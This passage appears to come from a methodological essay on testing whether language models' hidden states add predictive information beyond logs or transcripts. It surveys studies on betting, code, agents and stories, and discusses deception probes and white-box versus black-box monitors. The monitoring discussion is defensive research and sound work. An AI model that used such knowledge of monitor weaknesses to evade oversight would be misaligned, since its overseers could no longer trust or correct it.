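| loss, loss, win | $100 | 1 win | 0.10 |
| loss, win, loss | $100 | 1 loss | 0.20 |
| win, loss, loss | $100 | 2 losses | 0.30 |

The three orders are equally likely. A baseline with only the balance and the round number cannot distinguish them, so it predicts 0.20 every time and has an R² of 0. The prompt lists the results, so the hidden state can encode the streak and predict all three ratios, a gain in R² of 1. If the baseline also includes the last result, its R² rises to 0.75 and the gain falls to 0.25. Adding the length of the streak reduces the gain to 0.

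In the betting study, Lee and colleagues used a random forest to remove the effects of the balance and the round number before fitting their main readouts, but they did not remove the effects of the streak or the earlier bets. The models responded strongly to wins and losses, so some of what those readouts predicted could well have come from recent history. A separate nested comparison in the study used a much richer log, with 65 covariates.

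### Giving both models the same flexibility

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, give a definition of the gain that does not depend on any particular learner. The importance of a group of variables is

ψ = V(f) − V(f₋),

where f is the best possible prediction function that uses all the variables, f₋ is the best one that ignores the group, and V is a measure of predictive performance such as R². For the slot machine, the group is the hidden state. They warn that overly simple models can give misleading estimates of ψ, and recommend flexible learners, for example tree-based methods or neural networks with settings chosen by cross-validation, to reduce the risk.

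The two models need comparable flexibility. If a researcher fits the baseline with linear regression and the full model with a random forest, the forest can find nonlinear effects and interactions among the covariates that the regression cannot, so the R² may rise even if the hidden state is pure noise. Using ridge regression for both does not fully solve this, because the hidden state gives the full model thousands of nonlinear functions of the prompt, while the baseline has only the covariates the researcher chose. One solution is to add nonlinear terms and interactions to the baseline, then check whether a random forest or another flexible learner predicts the bets better than this baseline from the same covariates.

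If the claim is that the prediction could not have been made from the log, the baseline needs a learner that can make good use of the log. The baseline's flexibility should still have limits, since a perfect predictor with the whole prompt would leave no gain from adding the internal states.

The full model and the baseline also have to be tuned equally. If a researcher tries 40 versions of the full model (eight layers of the network with five penalty strengths each), fits the baseline once with default settings, and then picks the full version with the best held-out score, some of that version's advantage over the baseline will be luck. The researcher should search properly over both models' settings, using only the training data.

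Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, followed this approach in a study of 444 programming tasks. He tried to predict whether Qwen3-4B, a small open model, would write correct code at its first attempt, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The score was AUC (another name for AUROC). The hidden states scored 0.881, and 0.842 after he removed the linear effect of the prompt's length from each of their dimensions. He then tested how well four types of learner could do with the length alone, tuning each one inside the training data:

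| Learner given only the prompt's length | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.657 |
| Random forest | 0.642 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.649 |
| Small neural network | 0.657 |

The more flexible learners did no better than logistic regression, so the baseline's linear form does not explain the hidden states' lead. But a flexible learner cannot make up for a missing covariate. The tasks came in three levels of difficulty, and a task's level would be an obvious addition to the log. Part of the hidden states' lead over prompt length may just reflect the difference between easy and hard tasks.

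Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no single level of baseline flexibility is enough to make the gain trustworthy for every dataset. They consider tests of whether two variables, such as the hidden state and the bet, are unrelated once a third, such as the log, is known. If the third variable is continuous, a test that keeps its false-positive rate below 5% for every possible distribution will also detect a real relationship at most 5% of the time. Roughly, this is because no two decisions have exactly the same log, so a sufficiently irregular function of the log could explain any pattern in the data.

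The theorem does not apply if the log takes only a few values. The prompt condition and the last result alone give 64 combinations, and a researcher could compare decisions within each one. But adding the balance, the round number and the earlier bets soon leaves most combinations with a single decision. The researcher then has to assume something about how bets depend on the log, for instance that small changes in the balance have small effects. Shah and Peters conclude that choosing a suitable test requires knowledge of the subject. For the slot machine, that includes knowing that a constant stake produces a reciprocal curve.

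### When the baseline is too large

Weak baselines inflate the gain, and including every covariate and every interaction can weaken a baseline. With too many columns, it can fit the noise in its training data and predict new decisions badly.

For ordinary least-squares regression with normally distributed covariates, the expected squared error on new data is approximately

σ² × (1 + p / (n − p − 1)),

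where σ² is the variance that the covariates cannot explain, p is the number of columns and n is the number of training decisions. Suppose five covariates truly explain 20% of the variance in the bets, and the researcher has 500 training decisions. With the outcome's variance set to 1, σ² is 0.8.

| Useful columns | Useless columns | Approximate held-out R² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.10 |
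| 5 | 100 | −0.01 |

A baseline can easily end up with 100 useless columns, since multiplying the 31 prompt columns by only four other covariates gives 124 products. If the full model then uses a well-chosen ridge penalty and reaches an R² of 0.19 by recovering the same five covariates from the hidden state, the apparent gain of 0.20 comes entirely from the baseline's overfitting.

A penalty on large weights, tuned on the training data, prevents most of this damage by shrinking the weights on useless columns towards zero. The full model may need separate penalties for the covariates and the hidden state. A single penalty strong enough to control the weights on thousands of hidden-state entries can also suppress those on a few useful covariates, which makes the full model worse and understates the gain from adding the hidden state.

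A predictor can ignore extra covariates, so adding them should not lower the baseline's held-out R². If R² clearly falls, the fitted baseline is some way from the best possible one, and the gain over it is unreliable.

### Enlarging the baseline in stages

Any single baseline can be disputed, so a researcher can build several, each containing the one before, and plot how much adding the internal states improves prediction over each. The following sequence would suit the slot machine, with invented scores to show how one might read the result.

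| Stage | Added to the baseline | Baseline R² | Full R² | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing (predicts the mean) | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1 | balance, its reciprocal, round | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 2 | prompt condition | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 3 | last result, streak, wins so far | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | curves and interactions | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 5 | earlier bets and their ratios | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

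Before looking at any gain, the researcher should fix the stages, the learner, the range of settings to try and the stage that will supply the main result. Otherwise the researcher may be tempted to stop adding covariates while the gain still looks good. Every stage should use the same folds, so that differences between the scores do not come from the split.

At stage 0, the gain is the readout's own score. More than half of it disappears here once the baseline includes the balance, the round and the prompt condition. The 0.04 that remains at stage 4 suggests that the hidden state predicts something about the bet that the current circumstances and the record of wins and losses do not. Adding the earlier bets to the baseline removes most of that remaining gain. Either the hidden state reflects a tendency already visible in the model's past betting, or it carries a copy of the bets listed in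 the prompt. In both cases, a monitor with access to the full log would gain only 0.01. If the gain had stayed at 0.04 through stage 5, there would be a much stronger case that the hidden state contains information missing from the log, although a covariate that no one thought to include could still explain the gain. A baseline that reads the prompt's text can catch some of these omitted covariates.

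The gain can rise from one stage to the next. Suppose the hidden state contains only the sum of two independent quantities with equal variance, the model's boldness and its balance, and the bet depends on boldness alone. Without the balance in the log, a readout can predict half the variance in the bets. With it, the full model can subtract the balance from the sum and recover the boldness exactly, so the gain rises from 0.5 to 1. Plotting the two R² scores along with the gain helps explain such a rise. If the full model's score has improved, the new covariate may have helped it extract information from the hidden state, as in this example. A drop in the baseline's score is probably due to overfitting.

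## Baselines that read the text itself

A hand-made log contains only what the researcher thought to record. This is manageable for the slot machine, because a program writes each prompt from a template and a complete log holds every fact that varies. Most tasks have no template, though. When a model answers a customer or writes code, its decision can depend on wording that no one has turned into covariates, and the hidden state will reflect that wording. Researchers can then use the text itself as the baseline's input. Methods range from counting tokens to giving the text to another language model.

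Most published comparisons of this kind fit one readout on the text and another on the hidden states, then check which scores higher. Few also fit a readout on both together, as the nested test requires.

### Beating a baseline and adding to it

Write S(B), S(H) and S(B, H) for the held-out scores of readouts that receive the baseline information, the hidden state, and both. A readout with both inputs can give the baseline a weight of zero, so S(B, H) should be at least as high as S(H), apart from losses to overfitting. The nested gain is therefore at least as large as the hidden state's lead in a comparison of separate models:

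S(B, H) − S(B) ≥ S(H) − S(B).

If a hidden state beats the baseline by 0.05, adding it to the baseline should raise the score by at least 0.05. A study that tests the two in separate models can therefore show that there is a gain, but it gives only a minimum for the gain's size.

If the hidden state predicts worse than the baseline, the right-hand side is negative, so the inequality doesn't establish whether the gain is zero or large. In the part-of-speech example from conditional probing, the representation alone scored 55 points below the baseline, yet adding it to the baseline raised the score by 5 points.

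### Prompt length

The number of tokens in the prompt is the text baseline that takes the least computation. In Di Cicco's study, Qwen3-4B solved 178 of 444 programming tasks at its first attempt. Prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the hidden states, averaged over 50 random splits of the tasks. The two predictors were fitted separately, but a well-fitted readout that used both inputs should improve on length alone by at least the same 0.224.

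Di Cicco's other figure, 0.842, is harder to interpret. It is the standalone score of a hidden state from which he had removed the linear effect of length, which is not the same as a gain over length. (With ordinary least squares and R² on the training data, the two would be equal. AUROC does not add up in this way.)

The altered state could still contain a function of length, such as its square. This cannot explain the score, because none of the four types of learner that Di Cicco tried scored above 0.657 using length alone. His adjustment may also remove too much. If harder problems tend to have longer descriptions, removing length also removes some information about difficulty. The fall from 0.881 to 0.842 is therefore a poor measure of how much the original readout relied on length.

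A baseline that uses the words of the problem would be a much more demanding test.

### Word counts

A standard way to turn words into numbers is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It counts how often each word occurs in a text and gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. In the simplest version, the weight is

count in this text × log(number of texts / number of texts that contain the word).

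If "deadline" occurs twice in one conversation and appears in 10 of 1,000 conversations, its weight is 2 × ln(100), or about 9.2. A word that appears in all 1,000 has a weight of zero. A logistic regression on these weights predicts the decision.

Mendi and Bent (2026) used this baseline in *Why2Speak*, a study of when an assistant should join a group conversation. Qwen3-8B, an open model that can answer with or without written reasoning, read part of a conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. The readouts predicted that decision from hidden states recorded before the model began to reason and after it had finished. Mendi and Bent used only the training data to choose which layer to read. They also compared conversations only with others built in the same way, because a readout could otherwise have succeeded by detecting which of two sources a conversation came from.

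| Version of the model | When the state was recorded | AUROC, hidden state | AUROC, word counts of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with reasoning | before reasoning | 0.664 ± 0.034 | 0.631 ± 0.053 |
| Original, with reasoning | after reasoning | 0.976 ± 0.045 | 0.631 ± 0.053 |
| Trained to decide at once | before the answer | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before the model reasons, its hidden state scores 0.664, only 0.033 more than the word counts, and this gap is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Someone who compared 0.664 only with chance, 0.5, might have concluded that the model already had a leaning. The word-count score suggests that most of this leaning can be predicted from the conversation.

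After reasoning, the lead is 0.345. However, the word counts cover only the conversation, while the hidden state follows sampled reasoning that may well end by stating the decision. Mendi and Bent warn that a readout at this point may recover what the model has just written. On 196 items, they also recorded hidden states a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning. The AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68 at these points and 0.976 at the end. This could mean that the model decides late, or only that it writes its decision in the last few lines. A word-count baseline that also received the reasoning up to each point would help distinguish these explanations.

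The last row of the table avoids the problem because Mendi and Bent had trained this version to answer immediately. Its hidden state and the word counts come from the same text, so the hidden state's lead of 0.376 cannot come from extra text. But the decision is the next token, and a language model computes next-token probabilities from its final hidden state in a nearly linear step. A linear readout just before the answer was therefore almost certain to succeed, and a monitor using it could detect the decision only a moment before it appeared.

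The result before reasoning also depends on the type of conversation. The figures above come from three-line contexts. On complete conversations, Mendi and Bent found that hidden states predicted the model's decisions modestly better than the text did, even before reasoning. A readout trained on the three-line contexts performed close to chance on complete conversations.

Word counts ignore order. A slot machine history of loss, loss, win has the same counts as win, loss, loss, although the first player has just won and the second is on a losing streak.

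### Text embeddings

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Unlike simple word counts, it can account for word order and context. A readout on a text's embedding is also more comparable to a readout on hidden states, because each uses a few thousand numbers that a large network computed from the same words.

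In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used two such baselines to study how far ahead hidden states predict the course of a story. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories when instructed to write a long story. Another language model then marked 23,355 main events in the stories and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters, in the outside world, or some combination of these. Three people checked a sample of 30 stories, and at least two of them accepted 91.9% of the marked events.

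At the end of each event in a story, Jung and colleagues used a readout on the model's hidden state to predict the labels of later events. Two text baselines received the story up to the same character. One used an embedding of the whole text so far, and the other averaged the embeddings of the text's successive parts. The researchers fitted all the readouts by the same procedure and tested them on held-out stories. They counted the hidden states as better only if the hidden-state readout beat both text baselines by a statistically significant margin.

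The score was average precision, which is computed by ranking all cases by predicted probability, finding the share of true cases among those ranked at least as high as each true case, and averaging these shares. A constant prediction scores the frequency of the outcome, whereas under AUROC it scores 0.5. The table gives the results for the next event, averaged over the three labels. The first two columns of scores are derived by subtraction from the figures Jung and colleagues report.

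| Model | Constant prediction | Better text baseline | Hidden state | Lead over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 | 0.041 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 | 0.081 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 | 0.081 |

Predictions from the hidden states improve on a constant prediction by 0.190 to 0.282. The better text baseline achieves 57% to 81% of that improvement without access to the model that wrote the story.

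From the second event onwards, hidden states never significantly beat both text baselines, although they beat a constant prediction at least four events ahead in every model and up to nine events ahead in Gemma. Much of their apparent predictive power for later events may therefore come from what any reader could infer from the story. For example, a story with an unresolved quarrel is likely to contain more changes between characters, regardless of any plan in the model's hidden states.

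Because the models are separate, each lead in the table is the minimum gain from adding hidden states to that baseline. For later events, hidden states have no lead, so the gain is unknown. The embedding and the hidden state could each predict a different part of the outcome, in which case a readout using both would do better than either alone. Jung and colleagues found that hidden states stop beating the text after one event, but they may still improve predictions when combined with it.

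The hidden states' leads also depend on which text embedding they are compared with. For the three models other than Gemma, an embedding of only the last three sentences predicted the next event better than either main text baseline. It still scored below the hidden states, but for those models the lead over the best available text predictor is smaller than the table shows. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that stronger text-based predictors have yet to be tried.

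### Text features and the observed choice

In Sion's experiment on paths not taken, the text baseline outperformed the readout of the model's hidden state. Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small world with two branching routes and chose A or B. The task was then to identify, from six candidates, the place two steps along the route the model did not choose. The baseline used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but did not trace the routes. Each test item was a pair of related worlds, and a prediction counted only if it was right in both, so random guessing would succeed on 1/36 of pairs, or 2.8%. On 293 pairs from 200 families of worlds, the baseline succeeded on 19.5% and the readout on 2.0%, a difference of 17.4 percentage points (95% interval 12.9 to 22.0).

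The cut-off from the previous section would normally exclude the observed choice, because the model chooses after the researcher saves the hidden state. This baseline can use the choice because the outcome is a fact about the other route, which the choice does not reveal. The baseline represents an observer who sees the choice and then works out what the model passed over.

Sion also used a simple text check to improve the experiment before recording any activations. The readout was originally meant to predict the final place on the route not taken. In all 300 trial worlds, that place had the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a program that looked for the smallest number would have got every answer right. Sion replaced the target, but the seven features and the choice still predicted the new one about seven times as well as chance, which was 0.028. A readout that scored 0.10 would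 have been well above chance but would have predicted the target only half as well as the text did.

Under the separate design, this result cannot show that the hidden state adds nothing. Sion's later checks also found a fault in the readout, which had to match the hidden state to fixed representations of the candidates' names. It could not reliably identify even names that the prompt linked directly to the chosen action. Simpler linear readouts on the same kind of hidden state recovered the model's choice with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00.

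When Sion replaced the fixed representations with ones taken from the model as it read each name, the score on development data rose to 0.688. The baseline that used the elimination shortcut mentioned earlier still scored higher, at 0.818. The fixed representations had fallen short of a baseline at least partly because the readout was poor, whereas the new ones did so because of the task's design. A researcher who finds no gain should check that the readout can recover something the hidden state is known to contain before attributing the result to the hidden state.

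### A log of an agent's behaviour

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, fitted all three readouts: one on observable behaviour, one on hidden states and one on both. They studied agents, language models that act in several rounds and receive feedback after each. In TextCraft, the agent had to make an item by following multi-step recipes. In WebShop, it had to find and buy a product that matched a request. Three small open models each played 800 episodes in each environment, and the readouts predicted at each round whether the episode would fail.

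The behavioural readout used five measures:

- the average log-probability of the tokens in the agent's current action
- the same average over the earlier rounds
- the number of tokens generated
- the length of the text so far
- the number of earlier rounds in which the feedback contained words such as "error" or "invalid"

The score reflects a practical use. In each of the first six rounds, the system stops an episode if the predicted risk of failure is above a threshold. Ruan and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 95% of the episodes that would have succeeded survived every check, and then measured what share of all generated tokens the early stops saved. Spotting a failure in round 1 therefore counts for more than spotting it in round 5. They report these savings for two of the six combinations of model and environment:

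| Input to the readout | WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 9.9% | 24.8% |
| Hidden state | 41.6% | 42.2% |
| Both | 41.5% | 45.0% |

The nested design shows how much the hidden state and the behavioural measures each add to the other. Adding the hidden state to the behavioural measures saves a further 31.6 percentage points in WebShop and 20.2 in TextCraft. Adding the behavioural measures to the hidden state changes the saving by −0.1 and 2.8 points respectively, which Ruan and colleagues treat as no improvement. Over 20 repetitions with different splits, the savings from the combined readout had standard deviations of 15.8 points in WebShop and 12.5 in TextCraft. The pattern was similar in the other four combinations, where behaviour alone was weaker than the hidden state and combining them did not help.

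They conclude that the hidden states already encode the information in the behavioural readout. The result supports the slightly weaker claim that the five measures do not help to predict failure once the readout uses the hidden state. This could be true even if the hidden state contains no count of past errors, because it may contain something that predicts failure so much better that adding the count does not help.

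It is unclear how much of the gain would remain with a better baseline, because none of the five measures uses the content of the task or of the agent's actions. In the first round of TextCraft, the hidden states of the two Qwen models predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.86 and 0.81, while the behavioural readout was barely better than chance. The agent has done very little by then, so much of the signal could come from the task description. An item that takes five steps to make is presumably harder than one that takes two, and a person could notice this by reading the task. Ruan and colleagues kept all attempts at a task on the same side of each split. This stops a readout from memorising individual tasks, but the readout can still learn what hard tasks have in common.

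They limit their conclusion to the behavioural features they tested and suggest that the same procedure could test richer monitors that read a structured record of the agent's actions. Until someone runs that test, the experiment is good evidence that hidden states improve predictions made from a log of five numbers, but weak evidence that they improve predictions made from the transcript.

### Another language model as the reader

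Another language model is the most capable automated reader of a transcript. It can follow an argument, detect a contradiction and recognise a difficult task without anyone listing these as covariates. It is also a realistic alternative to using internal states, because an organisation can monitor a model by having a second one read its transcripts, without recording any activations.

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), proposed to judge readouts in roughly this way. They compared a white-box monitor, which had the readout's scores for each token, with a black-box monitor, which did not. They call the difference the black-to-white performance boost:

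boost = performance with internal access − performance without it.

For existing readouts trained to detect deceptive answers, they found the boosts "weak but encouraging".

The boost is a nested gain if both monitors see the whole transcript and differ only in that the white-box monitor also receives the readout's scores. Suppose a black-box monitor has an AUROC of 0.90, a readout alone has 0.85, and the two together reach 0.92. The readout alone is 0.05 below the black-box monitor, but adding it gives a boost of 0.02. If the white-box monitor received the readout's scores without the transcript, the boost would only be a difference between two separate models.

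A language model used as a baseline also needs to be fitted to the task. Without fitting, a model that ranks cases well may still give probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, and its predictions won't account for the habits of the model being predicted. Mendi and Bent's results show how badly an unfitted model can do, although their task was to decide when to speak, not to predict another model's decision. Without examples or reasoning, GPT-4o missed every occasion on which it should have spoken, while GPT-5.1 spoke on 47% of the occasions when it should have stayed silent. The simplest remedy is to add the language model's score to the baseline's covariates and fit its weight on the training data. For the slot machine, a second language model could read each prompt and estimate the next bet as a share of the balance. That estimate would be logged in its own column, alongside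 the balance and the earlier bets.

An observer who can query the monitored model can get an even stronger baseline by running the same prompt repeatedly. If the gambler with $55 bets $10 in half of all runs, twenty repetitions will show roughly that. With enough repetitions the observer knows the probability of every bet, and a hidden state recorded at the end of the prompt cannot improve on this. The readout's only remaining advantage is that, once trained, it takes almost no computation, whereas each repetition takes a full run of the model.

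Denamganaï (2026) argues in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a white-box monitor can outperform a reader of the transcript only on claims that the transcript does not settle. In the slot machine task, any competent reader can check whether the player has lost four rounds in a row. The transcript may not settle whether the player will stop once it has recovered its losses, if the model has written no plan. A test made up of claims like the first would show no benefit from internal access, even if the readout were perfect.

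Denamganaï studied a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes a hidden state in English and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description. He used the second model to judge competing descriptions and let it compare them with the real hidden state, which no human monitor can do. It picked the true description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of hidden states from other conversations. When the alternative was a fluent text that differed in a single false claim, it picked the true description only 60.2% of the time. That is about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance (35 cases, standard error 6.7 points).

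This experiment had no black-box monitor, so we can't calculate a boost over one. Someone reading the transcript could have found every false claim, because the conversation contained enough to refute each one. The result does show that a description can identify the right hidden state among many without being reliable about details. Whether such descriptions help with claims that the transcript can't settle remains untested.

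### Where the gains survive

The size of the hidden state's lead seems to depend heavily on how much of the text the baseline could use:

| Study | Outcome | Text available to the baseline | Readout with both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Cicco | code passes its tests | length only | no |
| Ruan and colleagues | agent fails its task | five summary measures | yes |
| Mendi and Bent, after reasoning | decision to speak | conversation, without the reasoning | no |
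| Mendi and Bent, before reasoning | decision to speak | conversation, as word counts | no |
| Jung and colleagues | type of a later event | whole story so far, as embeddings | no |
| Sion | place on the route not taken | seven features and the choice | no |

In the first three rows, the baseline lacks most of the relevant text, and the hidden states predict much better than it does. In the next two, the baseline covers the same text as the hidden state, and the hidden state predicts only slightly better or no better, except when the target is the next event in a story. Sion's readout predicted worse than its baseline, but the readout's faults make it hard to tell whether that result fits the pattern.

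Closeness to the output also seems to help. In Jung and colleagues' stories, hidden states predicted the next event better than the text did, but not any later event. Mendi and Bent found their clearest lead over a baseline given the same text in the model that was about to answer. The story result is more convincing than any comparison between studies, because Jung and colleagues kept the stories, baselines and fitting procedure the same while they varied the distance. An advantage at short range is not surprising, since a hidden state has to support the next few tokens. It is somewhat disappointing for monitoring, because it leaves little time to act.

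The sizes of the leads are not comparable across studies. They are measured in different quantities (0.09 in average precision, 0.09 in AUROC and 9 points in tokens saved), and even within one measure the room for improvement depends on the task. The outcomes differ too. Only Mendi and Bent predict the model's own choice between two actions, as a betting study would. Whether code works or an agent succeeds depends as much on the task's difficulty as on the model's decisions, so a baseline could predict these outcomes partly from the task description, which the weakest baselines did not use.

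A convincing test needs a baseline that reads the text and a readout that combines this baseline with the hidden states, but few of these studies have both. Ruan and colleagues fitted a readout with both inputs, but their baseline does not read the text. Jung and colleagues gave their baselines the whole story but did not combine them with the hidden states. The black-to-white boost could meet both requirements, provided that the researcher makes the monitor without internal access as good at reading the text as possible.

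## Choosing the internal features

After choosing a baseline, a researcher must decide which of the model's internal states to add to it. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so a 200-token prompt produces 8,400 hidden states for a single bet. The gain in predictive accuracy depends on which of these the researcher uses, whether a sparse autoencoder transforms them first, and how the regression handles so many variables.

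### States that already contain the answer

In the earlier example, the gambler with $55 bets $10, $15 or $20 with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The expected bet is $13.50, or 0.245 of the balance, and predicting this value minimises the expected squared error. Since these probabilities are computed from the last layer's hidden state, a readout of that state will almost always predict the bet better than the log does. That gain is close to trivial, because the readout recovers an answer the model has already computed and is about to print.

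Some commercial services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text, so an observer may not need the activations to get them. Where these probabilities are available, the baseline of any test that uses the last layers should include them.

The last layer can also lack information about the full decision. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, its last-layer state before the first digit only has to determine that digit, which is the same for $10 and $15. A middle layer might predict the full amount better.

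Very early layers have done little computation and mostly carry the words of the prompt, so a readout there may succeed by recovering facts that the researcher left out of the log. A gain over a rich log is therefore most informative when it comes from a middle layer. To check whether a middle layer already holds the finished answer, a researcher can use the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to that layer's state, and see whether the result matches the eventual bet.

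### Reading the state earlier

The other way to record the state further from the answer is to use an earlier token. In the sample prompt from the betting study, the line "Currently 4 consecutive losses" comes just before the two options, to bet or to stop. Only the highest permitted bet varies after that line, and it equals the balance stated near the top. A hidden state recorded at the end of the line can therefore reflect every relevant fact, although the model is not yet about to write a number.

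Recording the state earlier in the prompt loses information. In this prompt, the balance comes before the history of play, so a state recorded right after the balance cannot reflect the results listed later. If adding that state to the full log does not improve prediction, the reason may be that the model had not yet processed its losses.

An early gain in prediction is more useful to a monitor because it leaves time to intervene. How early a decision can be predicted depends on the task, especially for models that reason before they answer. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied models trained to forecast world events. When they forced a model to answer before reasoning, its answer and confidence largely matched those it would give afterwards. They used the spread of these early answers to decide which questions needed full reasoning,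 which cut the number of generated tokens by 30–47% without losing accuracy. In Mendi and Bent's conversations, by contrast, the state before reasoning predicted the decision barely better than word counts did.

Forced answering is also a baseline, since anyone who can make the model skip its reasoning can use it without access to hidden states. If the forced answer predicts the final decision as well as an early readout does, recording activations has little benefit.

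A researcher can also combine several positions instead of choosing one. Sarfati and colleagues argue that each hidden state compresses and filters what came before it, so that pooling across the text recovers signals that no single position retains. They tried three methods:

- Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all N tokens, (x₁ + … + x_N) / N.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average and learns from the training data which tokens should count most.
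- Covariance pooling records how pairs of learned directions vary together across the text.

Pooling internal states over written reasoning can again capture the answer itself, since the reasoning may state it. Sarfati and colleagues cut the text off before the final answer block. For two of their models, they also tracked smaller subsets that excluded reasoning that revealed the answer or a probability.

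### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

After choosing a layer and a position, the researcher can give the regression either the raw hidden state or its SAE features. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the hidden state only approximately. With the error written out, the formula from the first section becomes exact:

h = b + f₁d₁ + … + f_m d_m + e.

A linear readout of the raw state multiplies h by a list of weights w. Applying w to both sides gives

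w·h = w·b + f₁(w·d₁) + … + f_m(w·d_m) + w·e.

Each w·d is a single number, so a linear readout of the SAE features can reproduce every term on the right-hand side except w·e. If the part of the state that predicts the bet lies mostly in the error e, the features won't capture it.

This can happen even when the reconstruction is very good overall. If a hidden state's entries have a total variance of 100 and the direction that predicts the bet has a variance of 1, an autoencoder could lose that direction completely and still account for 99% of the variance.

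The error also has structure. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) found that a linear function of the original hidden state h could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. The unpredicted part appeared to contain fewer features that the autoencoder had yet to learn, which suggests that more of the missing features are in the predictable part, where a plain readout of h has access to them. A larger dictionary may not solve the problem, because they found that larger autoencoders mostly do badly on the same contexts as smaller ones.

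SAE features can also predict decisions better than the raw state h. Each feature is a nonlinear function of h that stays at zero below some threshold. For example, a feature that switches on only after three losses in a row would give a linear readout a step function that it could not compute from h directly. Which representation predicts better therefore has to be tested.

### SAE readouts against plain ones

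The main advantage of SAE features is that a person may be able to name them. But autoencoders aren't trained to find features that predict bets. A few discrete features might not easily capture a slight general tendency towards larger bets, even if that tendency is useful for prediction.

Evidence on steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a feature's direction to its hidden states, also suggests that being easy to name and being useful are different properties. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three models, including Gemma-2-9B. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, which means that in roughly 65%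 of pairs of autoencoders, the more interpretable one also steered better. When they kept only the features that steered best, the correlation fell to about zero. The study did not test whether features predict a model's decisions, so it bears on the betting test only by analogy.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did test prediction in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They expected SAE features to help where a concept is hard to detect, and the features did help on some datasets. But no ensemble of SAE and ordinary readouts consistently outperformed one of ordinary readouts alone. This comparison is close to a nested test with plain methods as the baseline. A post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, notes that few earlier studies had rigorously compared SAEs with standard baselines, and that most had used indirect measures such as reconstruction error.

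Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They trained readouts to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts of a different kind from those in the training data. SAE readouts did worse than linear readouts of the hidden state, which was part of the reason the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

The betting study fits this pattern, since adding the raw hidden state to its richest log improved prediction more than adding SAE features did. Lee and colleagues also tried to change Gemma's bets. The direction from the SAE readout left them unchanged, but one from a ridge readout, fitted to the same target on raw activations, raised the average ratio of bet to balance from 0.034 to 0.206 over the range of strengths they analysed. They did not compare the ridge direction with random ones, so the result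 is only suggestive.

On this evidence, the raw state should supply the main result, and SAE features should help interpret it. If the raw state improves prediction and the features do not, a researcher can add the reconstruction error e to the full model as a separate block of columns. If this recovers the gain, the signal lies in the part of the state that the SAE dictionary fails to reconstruct.

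### Removing one type of feature

SAE features let researchers test one type of internal information by leaving it out. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) did this with robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They labelled features as memorised (active only in a few specific episodes), reactive (tied to what is happening now) or predictive (tied to what happens later). They inspected a sample by hand and used a classifier for the rest.

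They then summarised each episode with statistics, such as the total activation of each type of feature, and used these to predict how the episode went. A second set of readouts left out the statistics for predictive features. The table shows the score with those statistics minus the score without them, for features taken from three parts of the policies' activations. Positive numbers mean the predictive features helped.

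| Outcome (score) | Current observation | Predicted future | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded (AUC) | −0.028 | +0.060 | +0.112 |
| Object put in place (AUC) | +0.208 | −0.001 | +0.010 |
| Target's progress towards its goal (R²) | +0.108 | +0.095 | −0.005 |
| Distance other objects moved (R²) | +0.128 | +0.129 | −0.582 |
| Acceleration of the movements (R²) | −0.027 | −0.204 | −0.222 |

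Mai and colleagues conclude that predictive features are associated more with how well the robot handles objects than with how smoothly it moves. This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is not very strong, because only 13 of the 27 differences they report are positive. The large negative differences, such as the fall of 0.582 in R², also suggest overfitting, since a readout need not use statistics that do not help.

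The experiment's baseline used other SAE statistics, not data an observer could log, so the experiment doesn't show that internal states add predictive information to a behavioural record. The statistics also summarise whole episodes, so they can include activations from after the object was in place, which would break the cut-off rule for a forecast.

### Choosing 200 features out of 131,072

In the betting study, Gemma placed 12,246 bets in the slot machine game under variable betting. With five folds, each readout had about 9,800 training bets and 131,072 SAE features to choose from. Lee and colleagues reduced the number of features before fitting:

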